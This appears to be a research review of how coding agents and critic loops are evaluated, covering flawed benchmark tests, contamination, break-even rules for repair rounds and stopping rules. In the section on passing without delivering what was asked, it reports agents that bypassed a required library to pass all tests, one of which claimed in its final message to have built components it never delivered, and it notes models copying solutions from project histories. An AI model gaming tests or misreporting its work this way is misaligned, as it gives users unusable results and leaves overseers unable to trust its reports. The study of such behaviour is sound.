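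BOBA's release covers much of the table. It includes the specifications, hidden tests, developers' solutions, transcripts of every evaluated run and the grading code, with a cryptographic hash for each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. However, future models may train on the published tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, which protects later scores but prevents outsiders from checking the items. Researchers who want to reuse their held-out cases can publish only the hash before the experiment and show the file to an auditor later. The auditor can confirm that the cases are the original ones, but would still need the harness logs to see how often anyone had scored a program on them.

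## What a pass on held-out tests does and does not show

Hiding the held-out answers from the critic keeps leaks from affecting the score, but the score still depends on the quality of the tests. In the second-largest task, the held-out tests could have three kinds of faults.

Held-out tests might accept wrong code. For example, if none of the held-out lists is short, the second draft passes without the None branch. The tests might also reject correct code. If they call the function `second_distinct`, a name the specification never mentions, the third draft fails because its function has a different name. They might also measure something other than what the user asked for. If the user wants a function other programs can import, but the tests only check the number on a web page, the coder can pass by putting the calculation into the page and leaving the function empty.

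### Tests that accept wrong code

The MBPP tests released with Jin and Chen's study of code reviewers never ran. Each test defined a function containing three assertions, which are statements that raise an error if a condition is false, but nothing called that function. A test for the second-largest task would have looked like this:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([3, 1, 2]) == 2
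    assert candidate([5, 5, 4]) == 4
    assert candidate([7]) is None
```

If a test's assertions are inside a function that is never called, Python doesn't run them, so any program that loads will pass. Farrag discovered this problem while replicating the study. All 533 reference programs had passed, and so had 252 buggy ones. Most of the other buggy programs didn't compile. Once Farrag called the assertions, 507 reference programs passed and none of the buggy ones did. The labels "correct" and "buggy" came from the benchmark, not the uncalled tests, but working tests would have shown that some labels were wrong.

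Tests that run can still be weak. The released HumanEval tests passed 12 of 164 buggy programs. For QuixBugs, a set of 40 short algorithms, the released tests passed 35 of the 40 buggy versions, and the hidden check was empty for 34 of the tasks.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which added many generated inputs to HumanEval's tests. As Farrag recounts, it exposed incorrect programs that the original tests had accepted, and its developers also reported mistakes in HumanEval's reference solutions. Many later studies therefore use the extended version, HumanEval+.

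Experts write the tests for programming contest sites, and many datasets treat a site's "accepted" verdict as ground truth. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) used five coding agents to look for wrong programs that AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, had accepted. For each of 106 problems, an agent received the problem statement and one human solution, but not the official tests or the programs under audit. It then wrote up to 50 inputs intended to make wrong programs fail, and the harness ran them on 20,375 accepted submissions.

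Because the tests could be wrong, the researchers took the expected output from eight accepted solutions and used slow brute-force programs to settle disputes. A separate validator, based only on the problem statement, checked that each input was legal. After these checks, OpenAI's Codex agent had exposed 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the accepted submissions. The five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4%. Human reviewers examined 203 of these findings and overturned none.

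Without the checks, the audit would have wrongly flagged many correct programs. Codex's tests first flagged 729 programs. The researchers withdrew 125 of those flags because the program's output matched that of most programs in a larger sample of accepted ones, and another 15 because the outputs differed only by rounding. Across all five agents, they also dropped 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs, more than the 906 that remained.

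The official tests were still slightly better at catching known bugs. When the researchers reran them on 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of logic bugs, while the agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. Codex missed 1,136 buggy programs that the official tests caught. An auditing agent is therefore most useful for adding to existing tests. In a study of blind critics, it could strengthen the held-out set before the experiment.

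How much a pass proves, like a critic's verdict, depends on how many of the coder's programs are correct. If every correct program and 5% of wrong ones pass the tests, about 1% of the passing programs are wrong when 80 of 100 final programs are correct, and about 17% are wrong when only 20 are correct.

### When the critic is right and the label is wrong

Faulty labels can make a good critic score badly. Farrag ran the 1,027 distinct programs in Jin and Chen's release on the strongest public tests. For 3.3% of them, the label disagreed with the tests or with a known counterexample. Some of these errors counted several times, because the 533 MBPP pairs contained only 91 distinct reference programs. Eight faulty reference programs appeared in 46 pairs, so a critic that correctly rejected them every time would have been scored as making 46 false rejections.

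The stronger tests also missed defects. Farrag examined all 135 programs that the audit had labelled correct but at least one model had rejected under the longest prompt. Of these, 77 were defective, 29 had ambiguous requirements, 23 had no defect that Farrag could find, and 6 kept an earlier classification. The last round of checking exposed 39 of the 77 defects, and for 29 of those, a model that rejected the program had already named the defect. Many of the defects were in Java translations of Python programs, where large integers overflow and remainders of negative numbers work differently.

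Of the 424 programs that the audit had labelled correct, 79 (about 19%) were defective. A perfect critic would have rejected all 79 and received a false rejection rate of about 19%. The six real models averaged 16.0% under the longest prompt, so the perfect critic would have looked worse than average. A critic that approved everything would have scored 0%.

Some of these defects are debatable. In 29 of the 79 programs, the only fault occurs at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for Java's usual type. Counting those programs as correct raises the corrected false rejection rate under the longest prompt from 5.9% to 8.7%.

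Labels can also unfairly penalize a critic for accepting a program. Jin and Chen prompted the models to ignore indentation errors, but 28 of the "buggy" MBPP programs were correct except for their indentation. A critic that followed the instruction and accepted them was marked wrong.

When a critic rejects a program labelled correct, researchers should ask for an input that makes the program fail, run the program on it, and compare the result with the specification before counting the rejection as a mistake. They should do this after the review-and-repair loop has finished, and apply any corrected label to every critic in the comparison. They should also check a sample of the programs that no critic rejected, because some may have defects that every critic missed.

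### Tests that reject right code

In one MBPP problem, the program must return the smallest number whose factorial is a multiple of a given number n. The printed example gives 4 as the answer for n = 5, but 4! is 24, which isn't a multiple of 5. A correct program returns 5 and so contradicts the example. Farrag noticed this conflict by checking the arithmetic, but tests for larger projects can reject correct code in ways that are much harder to spot.

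SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove such tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench and kept 500. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws:

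| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | A task for the code checker pylint has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour outside the description | 18.8% | A task for the mathematics library SymPy describes one problem, but the tests cover three. |
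| Other | 5.1% | – |

OpenAI audited tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it represents about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, which is already more than the 5% to 10% error rate estimated earlier in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. If a model couldn't pass any of those 82 tasks on merit, its legitimate score could be at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure real improvement.

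Narrow tests are especially unfair to a blind critic. It can't deduce the name `get_annotation` by reading the issue more carefully, but a critic that saw the failed import could supply it. In a comparison on such tasks, the leaked name would make the second critic seem better at reviewing code.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. On the LessWrong page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who had audited the entire benchmark estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

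These flaws affect much of the research on critics. Tao and colleagues tested their separate test writer on both benchmarks, and Gandhi and colleagues tested their small critics on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing two versions of a loop can still be informative because both are scored on the same faulty tests. The absolute scores are a much weaker measure of how often the code works.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the unstated requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be particularly useful for evaluating a critic, because a gain that disappears on the cleaner tasks probably came from guessing what the faulty tests required.

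### Answers the models already know

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on its tasks or solutions. The tasks come from public software projects, whose code and release notes are common training material. In one Django task, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly request. While working on this task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

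To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the description and the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had the official fix while it asked the questions, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases. These examples show that the models had memorised some tasks, but not how many.

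Hiding the held-out answers from the critic can't undo this exposure, because a memorized fix is in the model's weights. If a critic drew on memorized Django release notes to advise the coder to add `edit_only`, its advice would contain part of the held-out answer, even though the transcript would show no leak.

Comparing the same coder with and without the critic doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of memorization. Each review gives a model another chance to reproduce a memorized fix, and a critic from a different company may have memorized tasks that the coder hasn't. Some of the critic's apparent benefit could then come from memorization.

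Isolating the agent prevents a related problem, in which it finds the answer during the test. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes any project history later than the issue. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Avoiding contamination itself requires tasks that the model has not trained on, such as private tasks or tasks written after its training data ended.

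Xie and colleagues took the second approach in another experiment, with 41 Codeforces contest problems from March to June 2026. The official tests weren't available, so a coding agent supplied the tests. Fifty of its inputs, chosen at random, caught about 95% of the buggy programs in the test pool, and its tests beat five earlier methods at every number of inputs tried. Every new problem needs good tests, so agents may make it easier to replace contaminated problems.

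### Passing without delivering what was asked

A program can pass accurate tests and still not be what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a data table from a web page. The original was written in React, and the agent had to reproduce it in Angular, another web framework, as a library of components that other developers could reuse. The agent could read and run the original code, which served as the specification.

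The researchers checked the result with 222 browser tests, each covering one behaviour of the table. Because a library doesn't display anything by itself, the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use it. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, it could run them as often as it liked and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test code. In half of those twelve, the prompt warned the agent to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

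| Access to test results | Model | Scores out of 222 | Runs with library features bypassed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
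| Yes, without warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The last column comes from inspecting four features: selection, sorting, resizing and grid navigation. In seven runs, the demo had its own code for at least one of them, and the library either had a version that the demo never used or had none. One GPT-5.5 run put everything into a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library, although its final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the components it had built. The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it delivered a real library.

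Ma and colleagues confirmed the inspection by replacing the library's code for a feature with code that does nothing, then rerunning that feature's tests. If the demo relied on the library, some of the tests should fail. In one Claude run, disabling the resize code broke 12 of 29 resize tests. In a GPT-5.5 run that had also scored 222, all 29 still passed because the demo was using its own copy. The same happened for all 12 features that the library contained but the demo bypassed. In three other cases, where the inspection had found that the demo used the library, disabling the code made tests fail.

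The demos behaved like the original table, and these agents hadn't hard-coded answers or exploited a faulty test. The tests could check that behaviour, but not whether another developer could reuse the code. For someone who needed the library, the unfinished library that scored 189 would probably be more useful than the run that scored 221 without producing one.

The agents without test access wrote real libraries, but each library failed between 33 and 74 of the behavioural tests. The agents had written their own unit tests, which didn't cover interactions such as resizing a column. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough.

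Four Claude runs with access to the tests passed all 222 and still used the library for all four features, although they left out the file needed to publish it and wrote no tests of their own. The study covered only one task, with three runs for each combination of model and prompt, so it shows that access to the tests can lead a model to bypass the library, but not how often this happens.

A blind critic could catch the problem by static review if it identified the word "library" in the original request and checked whether the demo calls the library's code. A harness could also include the disabling check in its held-out tests, so that a demo with its own copy of a feature no longer gets full marks.

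### Grading on whether a maintainer would merge the code

Developers also reject patches that solve the stated problem but make the project harder to maintain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review patches that had passed the automated tests (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The maintainers judged many of the patches not good enough to merge.

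Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores patches partly on whether a maintainer would merge them. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for projects they maintain and spend over 40 hours on each task. Every task has a list of criteria. Some are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them, and a patch that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

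FrontierCode 2.0 largely keeps the grading methods that *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described for the first version. Hidden tests check behaviour, and automatic rules can limit which files a patch changes and by how much. If the agent writes tests, the harness can run them on the original code to check that they fail there. A language model checks qualities such as readability. Another tool uses a language model to adapt the hidden tests to the names in a patch, so that a correct solution doesn't fail just because the tests expect a different name, such as `get_annotation`.

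In one task, an agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text either way, so behavioural tests alone would have passed the patch. It still failed a blocking criterion, because the warning would be split if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output.

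FrontierCode therefore penalises agents for missing unstated requirements. SWE-bench Verified's narrow tests did this too, but they were unfair because agents could not have worked out the requirements. Version 2.0 of FrontierCode adds more criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug everywhere it occurs, and Cognition limits them to what an agent could reasonably deduce from the task description and the project's code. A blind critic can also check for these, since the evidence is in the project. It is still a matter of judgement whether an agent could reasonably have inferred a particular preference, as with the long warning.

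At launch in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. Cognition also found that code maintainers had merged was often unreliable as an answer key. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and reviewers frequently found subtle edge cases in the original changes.

This type of grading has its own sources of error. A language model judges some of the criteria, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes as a critic. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in grading errors for the first version, but they describe this in one place as fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro and in another as fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* marks the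 previous version "Not enough info", while Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified labels that benchmark "Flawed".

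## When another round of criticism helps and when it harms

Each round of criticism can lead the coder to fix a wrong program or break a correct one. When most drafts are wrong, the fixes usually outnumber the breaks. As more drafts become correct, fewer are left to fix and more can be broken, so the same critic and coder can raise the score in one round and lower it in the next.

### The break-even point

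Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, put this into a short formula. Let q be the share of programs that are correct before a round, a the repair rate and b the regression rate. The coder repairs a share a of the wrong programs, which make up 1 − q of the total, and breaks a share b of the correct ones. The new share is

q′ = q + (1 − q)a − qb.

The round helps if (1 − q)a is larger than qb. The two are equal when

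q = a / (a + b),

and above that share, another round does harm on average.

Suppose the repair rate is 0.30 and the regression rate is 0.10, so the break-even share of correct programs is 0.75. If 50 of 100 programs are correct, a round repairs 15 and breaks 5, and the share rises to 0.60. Two more rounds take it to 0.66 and 0.70, and with further rounds it levels off at 0.75. If 90 of the 100 are correct at the start, a round with an equally good critic and coder repairs 3 and breaks 9, and the share falls to 0.84.

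Each round multiplies the distance from the break-even share by 1 − a − b, which is 0.6 here. Writing q* for the break-even share and q₀ for the starting share, the share after t rounds is

q_t = q* + (1 − a − b)^t × (q₀ − q*).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already derived this equation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated both rates from one round of intrinsic self-correction and used them to predict the results of five rounds. The predictions closely matched the actual results for eight models on a range of benchmarks, including HumanEval. The paper calls q* an upper bound, but it is one only if the loop starts below it.

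Oracle stopping sets b to zero, so the limit becomes 100% no matter how low the repair rate is. This is why Huang and colleagues saw scores rise only with an oracle.

The formula also fits the study by Xiang and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5's reviews of Claude's drafts were harmful. GPT-5.5's repair and regression rates give a break-even share of 71%, but 91% of the drafts were already correct.

A harness can decide whether to revise each draft individually instead of treating them all like the average one. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same threshold to the probability that a particular draft is correct, given the critic's verdict. Suppose the critic rejects 10% of correct programs and accepts 20% of wrong ones. If half of all drafts are correct, an accepted draft has an 82% chance of being correct and a rejected one has an 11% chance. With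 a break-even point of 75%, the harness should stop after an acceptance and revise after a rejection. But if more than 96% of drafts are correct, even a rejected draft has a better than 75% chance of being correct, so the harness should stop whatever the verdict.

### Correct programs that did not stay correct

Gao and colleagues tested repeated revision without a stopping rule. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, revise each of 30 faulty Python functions three times, and repeated this five times for each of six kinds of feedback. They counted a program as correct only if it passed the visible tests and two further sets of tests that the model never saw.

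When the feedback was a trace of the current program's test results, 82.0% of programs were correct after the first revision, but only 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. The share of runs that had produced a correct program at some point still rose to 84.7% after the second revision, so counting a run as solved if any of its drafts passed would have shown an improvement.

There were 150 runs with this feedback, so the percentages imply that the second revision fixed 4 of 27 wrong programs and broke 26 of 123 correct ones. At those rates, the revision would fix as many programs as it broke if about 41% were already correct, half the actual share of 82%.

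The fall depended on the type of feedback. When the coder received only a pass or fail result, 70.0% of programs were correct after each of the first two revisions and 72.0% after the third, so the results don't support a general rule that more rounds hurt. The loop also required a revision even when the program had passed, which a sensible harness wouldn't do.

In a second experiment, the coder could return the program unchanged. Gao and colleagues took 27 of the tasks, froze one wrong and one correct program for each, and had the coder revise every program once under each kind of feedback, with five repeats. The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter version of the model. The last column is calculated from the first two using the formula.

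| Feedback | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of the current program | 120 of 135 | 4 of 135 | 97% |
| Pass or fail for the current program | 115 of 135 | 4 of 135 | 97% |
| None | 126 of 135 | 10 of 135 | 93% |
| Neutral text of the same length as the report | 119 of 135 | 17 of 135 | 88% |
| Outdated trace, from the wrong program | – | 34 of 135 | – |

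The outdated trace described the wrong program, but the prompt presented it as a report on the correct one. The model broke 34 correct programs when given the outdated trace, compared with 4 when given a current one. The difference of 22.2 percentage points (95% interval 8.9 to 37.0) was the only one of the six planned comparisons for this model to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model broke 12 programs with the outdated trace and 5 with the current one, a difference that could be due to chance.

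One function was supposed to encrypt text by shifting each letter four places, but the wrong version shifted letters by 12. When the smaller model was given the old failure report alongside the correct version, it changed the 4 back to 12 in all five repeats.

Some of this harm probably comes from giving the coder any long message that seems to invite an edit, since neutral text broke 17 programs. The current trace repaired nearly the same number of programs as the neutral text, but with the trace the coder left working code alone. The repair rates are too high to apply elsewhere because the experiment included only tasks that the 7-billion-parameter model had already solved.

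Outdated test results can easily get into a real loop. For example, when the critic reads the third draft, the conversation history may still contain the first draft's failure on [5, 5, 4]. To prevent this, the harness can store a hash of the program with each test result and withhold any result whose hash doesn't match the current draft.

Gao and colleagues built this check into a guarded version of the loop. The guard also required each revision to pass an extra set of tests, and otherwise kept the last version that had passed. They compared it with a loop that accepted every readable revision, using the 7-billion-parameter model and up to three steps. The unguarded loop broke 13 of 135 correct programs, and the guarded loop broke none. But the guarded loop repaired only 93 of 135 wrong programs, compared with 100 for the unguarded loop.

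On these counts, the guard produces more correct programs overall if more than 35% are correct at the start. But the evidence is thin. All 13 breaks came from three tasks, so the protective effect was not statistically significant, and the guard failed a preregistered test of whether it preserved enough successful completions. It also relied on extra trusted tests that many blind loops wouldn't have. The researchers tried similar guards on 24 bugs from real projects, but the agents finished so few tasks that the results provide little evidence either way.

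### When two critics share a mistake

A harness can try to reduce false acceptances by adding a second critic and accepting a program only if both approve it. If each critic accepts 20% of wrong programs and their mistakes are independent, both accept 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. Gao and colleagues add a term D for the extent to which the mistakes coincide:

joint false acceptance = f₁ × f₂ + D,

where f₁ and f₂ are the two critics' false acceptance rates. If D is 0.10, the joint rate is 14% instead of 4%. The second critic then approves 70% of the wrong programs that got past the first, so it catches far fewer of them than its own 20% error rate would suggest.

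With these numbers, D = 0.10 corresponds to a correlation of 0.63 between the critics' mistakes. Gao and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.64 between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models when each accepted 70% of the programs, though the 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.94.

Choosing a critic from another company doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The mistakes of the larger Qwen model and DeepSeek-Coder were almost uncorrelated (0.02), but 24.0% of the programs that DeepSeek-Coder accepted were wrong, compared with 4.1% for the larger Qwen model. Whether the critics' mistakes were independent also depended on how strict the critics were. When each accepted 75% of the programs, every pair shared more mistakes than chance would explain.

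A second critic also increases false rejections. If each critic rejects 10% of correct programs and their mistakes are independent, 19% of correct programs will fail at least one review.

### Repairing or starting again

A round of repair can help and still be a poor use of compute, because generating a new program might have helped more. The repair rate should be compared with the chance that a new program for the same problem would be correct. That chance is usually lower than the coder's overall pass rate, because the problems the coder fails tend to be hard.

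Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model writes a correct program 90% of the time on the easy ones and 30% of the time on the hard ones. The overall pass rate is 60%. But most failed drafts come from the hard problems, so resampling after a failure succeeds only 37.5% of the time. Repair has to succeed more often than that to be better than resampling.

Olausson and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 using a repair tree. The tree starts with the specification and branches into several initial programs. Each program that fails the visible tests branches into explanations of the failure, and each explanation leads to one or more repaired programs. They counted every program in the tree and generated the same number when resampling.

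When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for an APPS problem and made one repair to each, its success rate was 1.05 times that of writing 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs each, its success rate was 0.97 times that of writing 22 fresh programs. Repeatedly repairing a few drafts was therefore worse than starting with more drafts, because a larger set is more likely to include one that is nearly correct.

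Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor explanations of failures were limiting repair. At every budget they tried, GPT-3.5 did better with GPT-4's explanations of its failures than with its own, and better than with resampling. However, they measured the budget in number of programs, which left out GPT-4's higher price.

They also had 16 people explain 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, with two people per program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. Human explanations raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%, and from 3.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems. Of GPT-4's own 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. Seven of the human explanations also expressed uncertainty, while none of GPT-4's did.

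Those models are long out of date, but two studies repeated the comparison between repair and resampling on newer ones. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested three small Qwen coding models on MBPP+ with up to eight retries. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on HumanEval with up to five attempts. In both studies, repair used error output from the same tests that determined the score.

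| Coder | Benchmark | Solved with repair | Solved with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | MBPP+ | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | MBPP+ | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | MBPP+ | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | HumanEval | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | HumanEval | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HumanEval | 93.3% | 90.9% |

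Repair did worse than resampling with the smallest models and as well or better with the three largest. Verma attributes the worse results to anchoring, which İşcan also suggested as the reason that showing small models their failed code harmed their results. When Verma's models saw their failed program, 33% to 68% of their next attempts were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% with resampling.

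Staying close to the first draft does more harm when that draft is bad. Across six versions of the coding models, showing the coder its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong did the most harm where the coder's first attempts were weakest, with a correlation of 0.96. Adding the failed tests to that notice made no detectable difference. İşcan found that such information did help, but only enough to match resampling.

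Repair still has only a small advantage for larger models. Llama 3.3 70B solved four more problems out of 164 with repair, and Llama 4 Scout solved six more. Arimbur's repair loop always used the model's most likely output, while resampling used random variation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Neither study included the strongest models of 2026.

The two studies also seem to conflict on which method uses less compute. Arimbur's repair loop used 112,000 tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 231,000 for resampling. But the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling seems to have drawn all five programs for every problem. In Verma's study, both methods stopped at the first pass, and resampling used less compute for all three models.

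Good explanations still matter for newer models. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models 538 faulty Python programs, each with either a correct diagnosis or a confident one written to point to the wrong part of the code.

| Coder | Fixed with correct diagnosis | Fixed with wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
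| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

All five models also did better with a correct diagnosis than when they had to find the fault themselves. When asked separately, the models usually identified the wrong diagnoses as wrong, but they often followed them anyway. A harness might therefore reduce the damage by having the coder's model check each comment in a separate prompt and discarding those it rejects. The wrong diagnoses in this experiment were designed to mislead, so a critic's unintended mistakes may do less harm.

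### Why later rounds add less

The break-even formula is exact for a single round, but it predicts several rounds only if the repair rate stays constant. The rate usually falls because the loop fixes the easy programs first. Arimbur's HumanEval results, combined in the table across all seven models in the study, show this decline.

| Repair round | Unsolved before the round | Solved in the round | Repair rate |
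|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

If the first round's rate had continued, about 43 cases would have remained unsolved after four rounds, but 110 did. The rate fell even more steeply for Gao and colleagues' coder with current traces, from 82% in the first round to 15% in the second. CTRL, the trained critic described earlier, would have scored 22.0% on CodeContests after five rounds if its first-round rates had continued, but it reached only 16.2%.

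The break-even share falls as the repair rate falls. With a regression rate of 0.10, lowering the repair rate from 0.30 to 0.10 reduces the break-even share from 75% to 50%. If 66% of a loop's programs were correct, another round would increase that share at a repair rate of 0.30 but decrease it at 0.10.

Arimbur found that two rounds of repair provided 76% to 95% of the total gain, depending on the model and benchmark. The loop stopped as soon as a program passed, so extra rounds could not lower the score. Some first-round gains had little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, 17.1 percentage points, partly because its reasoning text had sometimes prevented the harness from extracting its first program. Models eventually repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors on HumanEval but only about 45% of wrong outputs.

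In the study by Jaiswal and colleagues, self-guided repair also found most of its solutions in the first two of five rounds. After that, the models kept returning to the same parts of the code. More reasoning didn't help, but each response was limited to 5,000 tokens, and most of the models often reached that limit before writing any code. More reasoning may still help a model that has enough tokens to finish.

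Jaiswal and colleagues also gave the models up to five rounds of wrong diagnoses, then let them try to repair the damage without any diagnosis. Most of the programs never recovered. The researchers blame the damaged code, but the models had already failed several times to fix the programs that reached this stage. Those programs were probably harder to begin with, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from the damage.

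Later rounds can also stall because the coder lacks information that the error messages don't provide. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, removed the error-handling code from 304 Java methods and had Qwen2.5-Coder 32B restore it. With five samples per method, four rounds of repair raised the success rate from 73.4% to 84.5%, with most of the gain in the first round. Giving the model context at the start, such as the available variables and how to construct each error, raised the rate to 86.2% without any repair. Combining the context with repair raised it to 96.2%.

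Adding repair to this context produced a gain of 10.0 points on the developers' tests, whose errors guided the repairs. The gain fell to 3.3 points when the methods also had to pass automatically generated tests that were not used in the repair loop.

### Stopping rules that need no answers

The simplest blind rule is to stop when the visible tests pass. In the recorded runs of Gao and colleagues, 29.5% of accepted programs were wrong when the only condition for stopping was that the coder declared its program correct. Also requiring the program to pass the visible tests cut this to 2.4%. The error rate would probably be higher for harder tasks, and the rule fails whenever the visible tests miss the fault, as they do with the second draft of the second-largest function.

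*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified to study how much coding agents gain by continuing after a test run passes. Qwen3.6-27B typically issued 18 more commands after its first passing test run. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple program for running coding agents, this extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, yet in at least 80% of them the model submitted the patch it already had.

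Their preferred rule waits until the same patch has passed twice. In a preregistered test on 386 new runs, it saved 23% of the cost and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point. The margin of error was too wide to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The loss from stopping early is

share of runs stopped × share of those whose patch would have changed × net repairs per change.

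Suppose a rule stops 80% of runs, the agent would have changed its patch in 40% of those, and every 100 changes would have fixed 10 more patches than they broke. Stopping then lowers the share of correct patches by 3.2 percentage points. If the agent would have changed only 10% of the patches in the stopped runs, the loss is 0.8 points. The harness can measure how often the rule stops a run and how often the agent would have changed its patch without the held-out answers, but it needs them to measure the net number of patches fixed.

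This explains why stopping early after a pass can suit one agent and not another. With mini-SWE-agent, Qwen changed its patch after a pass in 10% of the stopped runs, and early stopping lowered its score by 0.3 points. With the more elaborate SWE-agent, it did so in 40% of the stopped runs, and early stopping lowered its score by 2.8 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it fixed after a pass, so stopping early improved its score.

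Researchers can test stopping rules on recorded development runs, because a rule that only ends a run doesn't affect anything before that point. Yang and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point difference this way takes 56 tasks, compared with about 1,200 with separate runs for each rule.

Another rule lets the loop continue but saves the last version that passed the visible tests. If later revisions fail, the harness submits the saved version. This doesn't reduce computing, and in the study by Yang, Xue and colleagues it raised the score by only 0.3 points. An earlier estimate of 1.3 points was mostly a scoring error. The rule can't prevent damage that the visible tests don't cover, so a revision that passes both reference examples but loses the None branch would replace a correct program. If the harness also rejects every failing revision as a starting point, as the guard by Gao and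 colleagues did, it may block repairs that need two steps.

Capping the number of rounds limits both compute and damage. *SAFEdit*, a code-editing system from 2026, stops after three rounds, and Arimbur's results suggest that two rounds of repair are enough for most purposes. But a fixed cap doesn't account for how much work each draft needs. If each round breaks 10% of correct programs, two unnecessary rounds will break up to 19% of them. And under a three-round cap, a difficult program that needs a fourth round won't get one.

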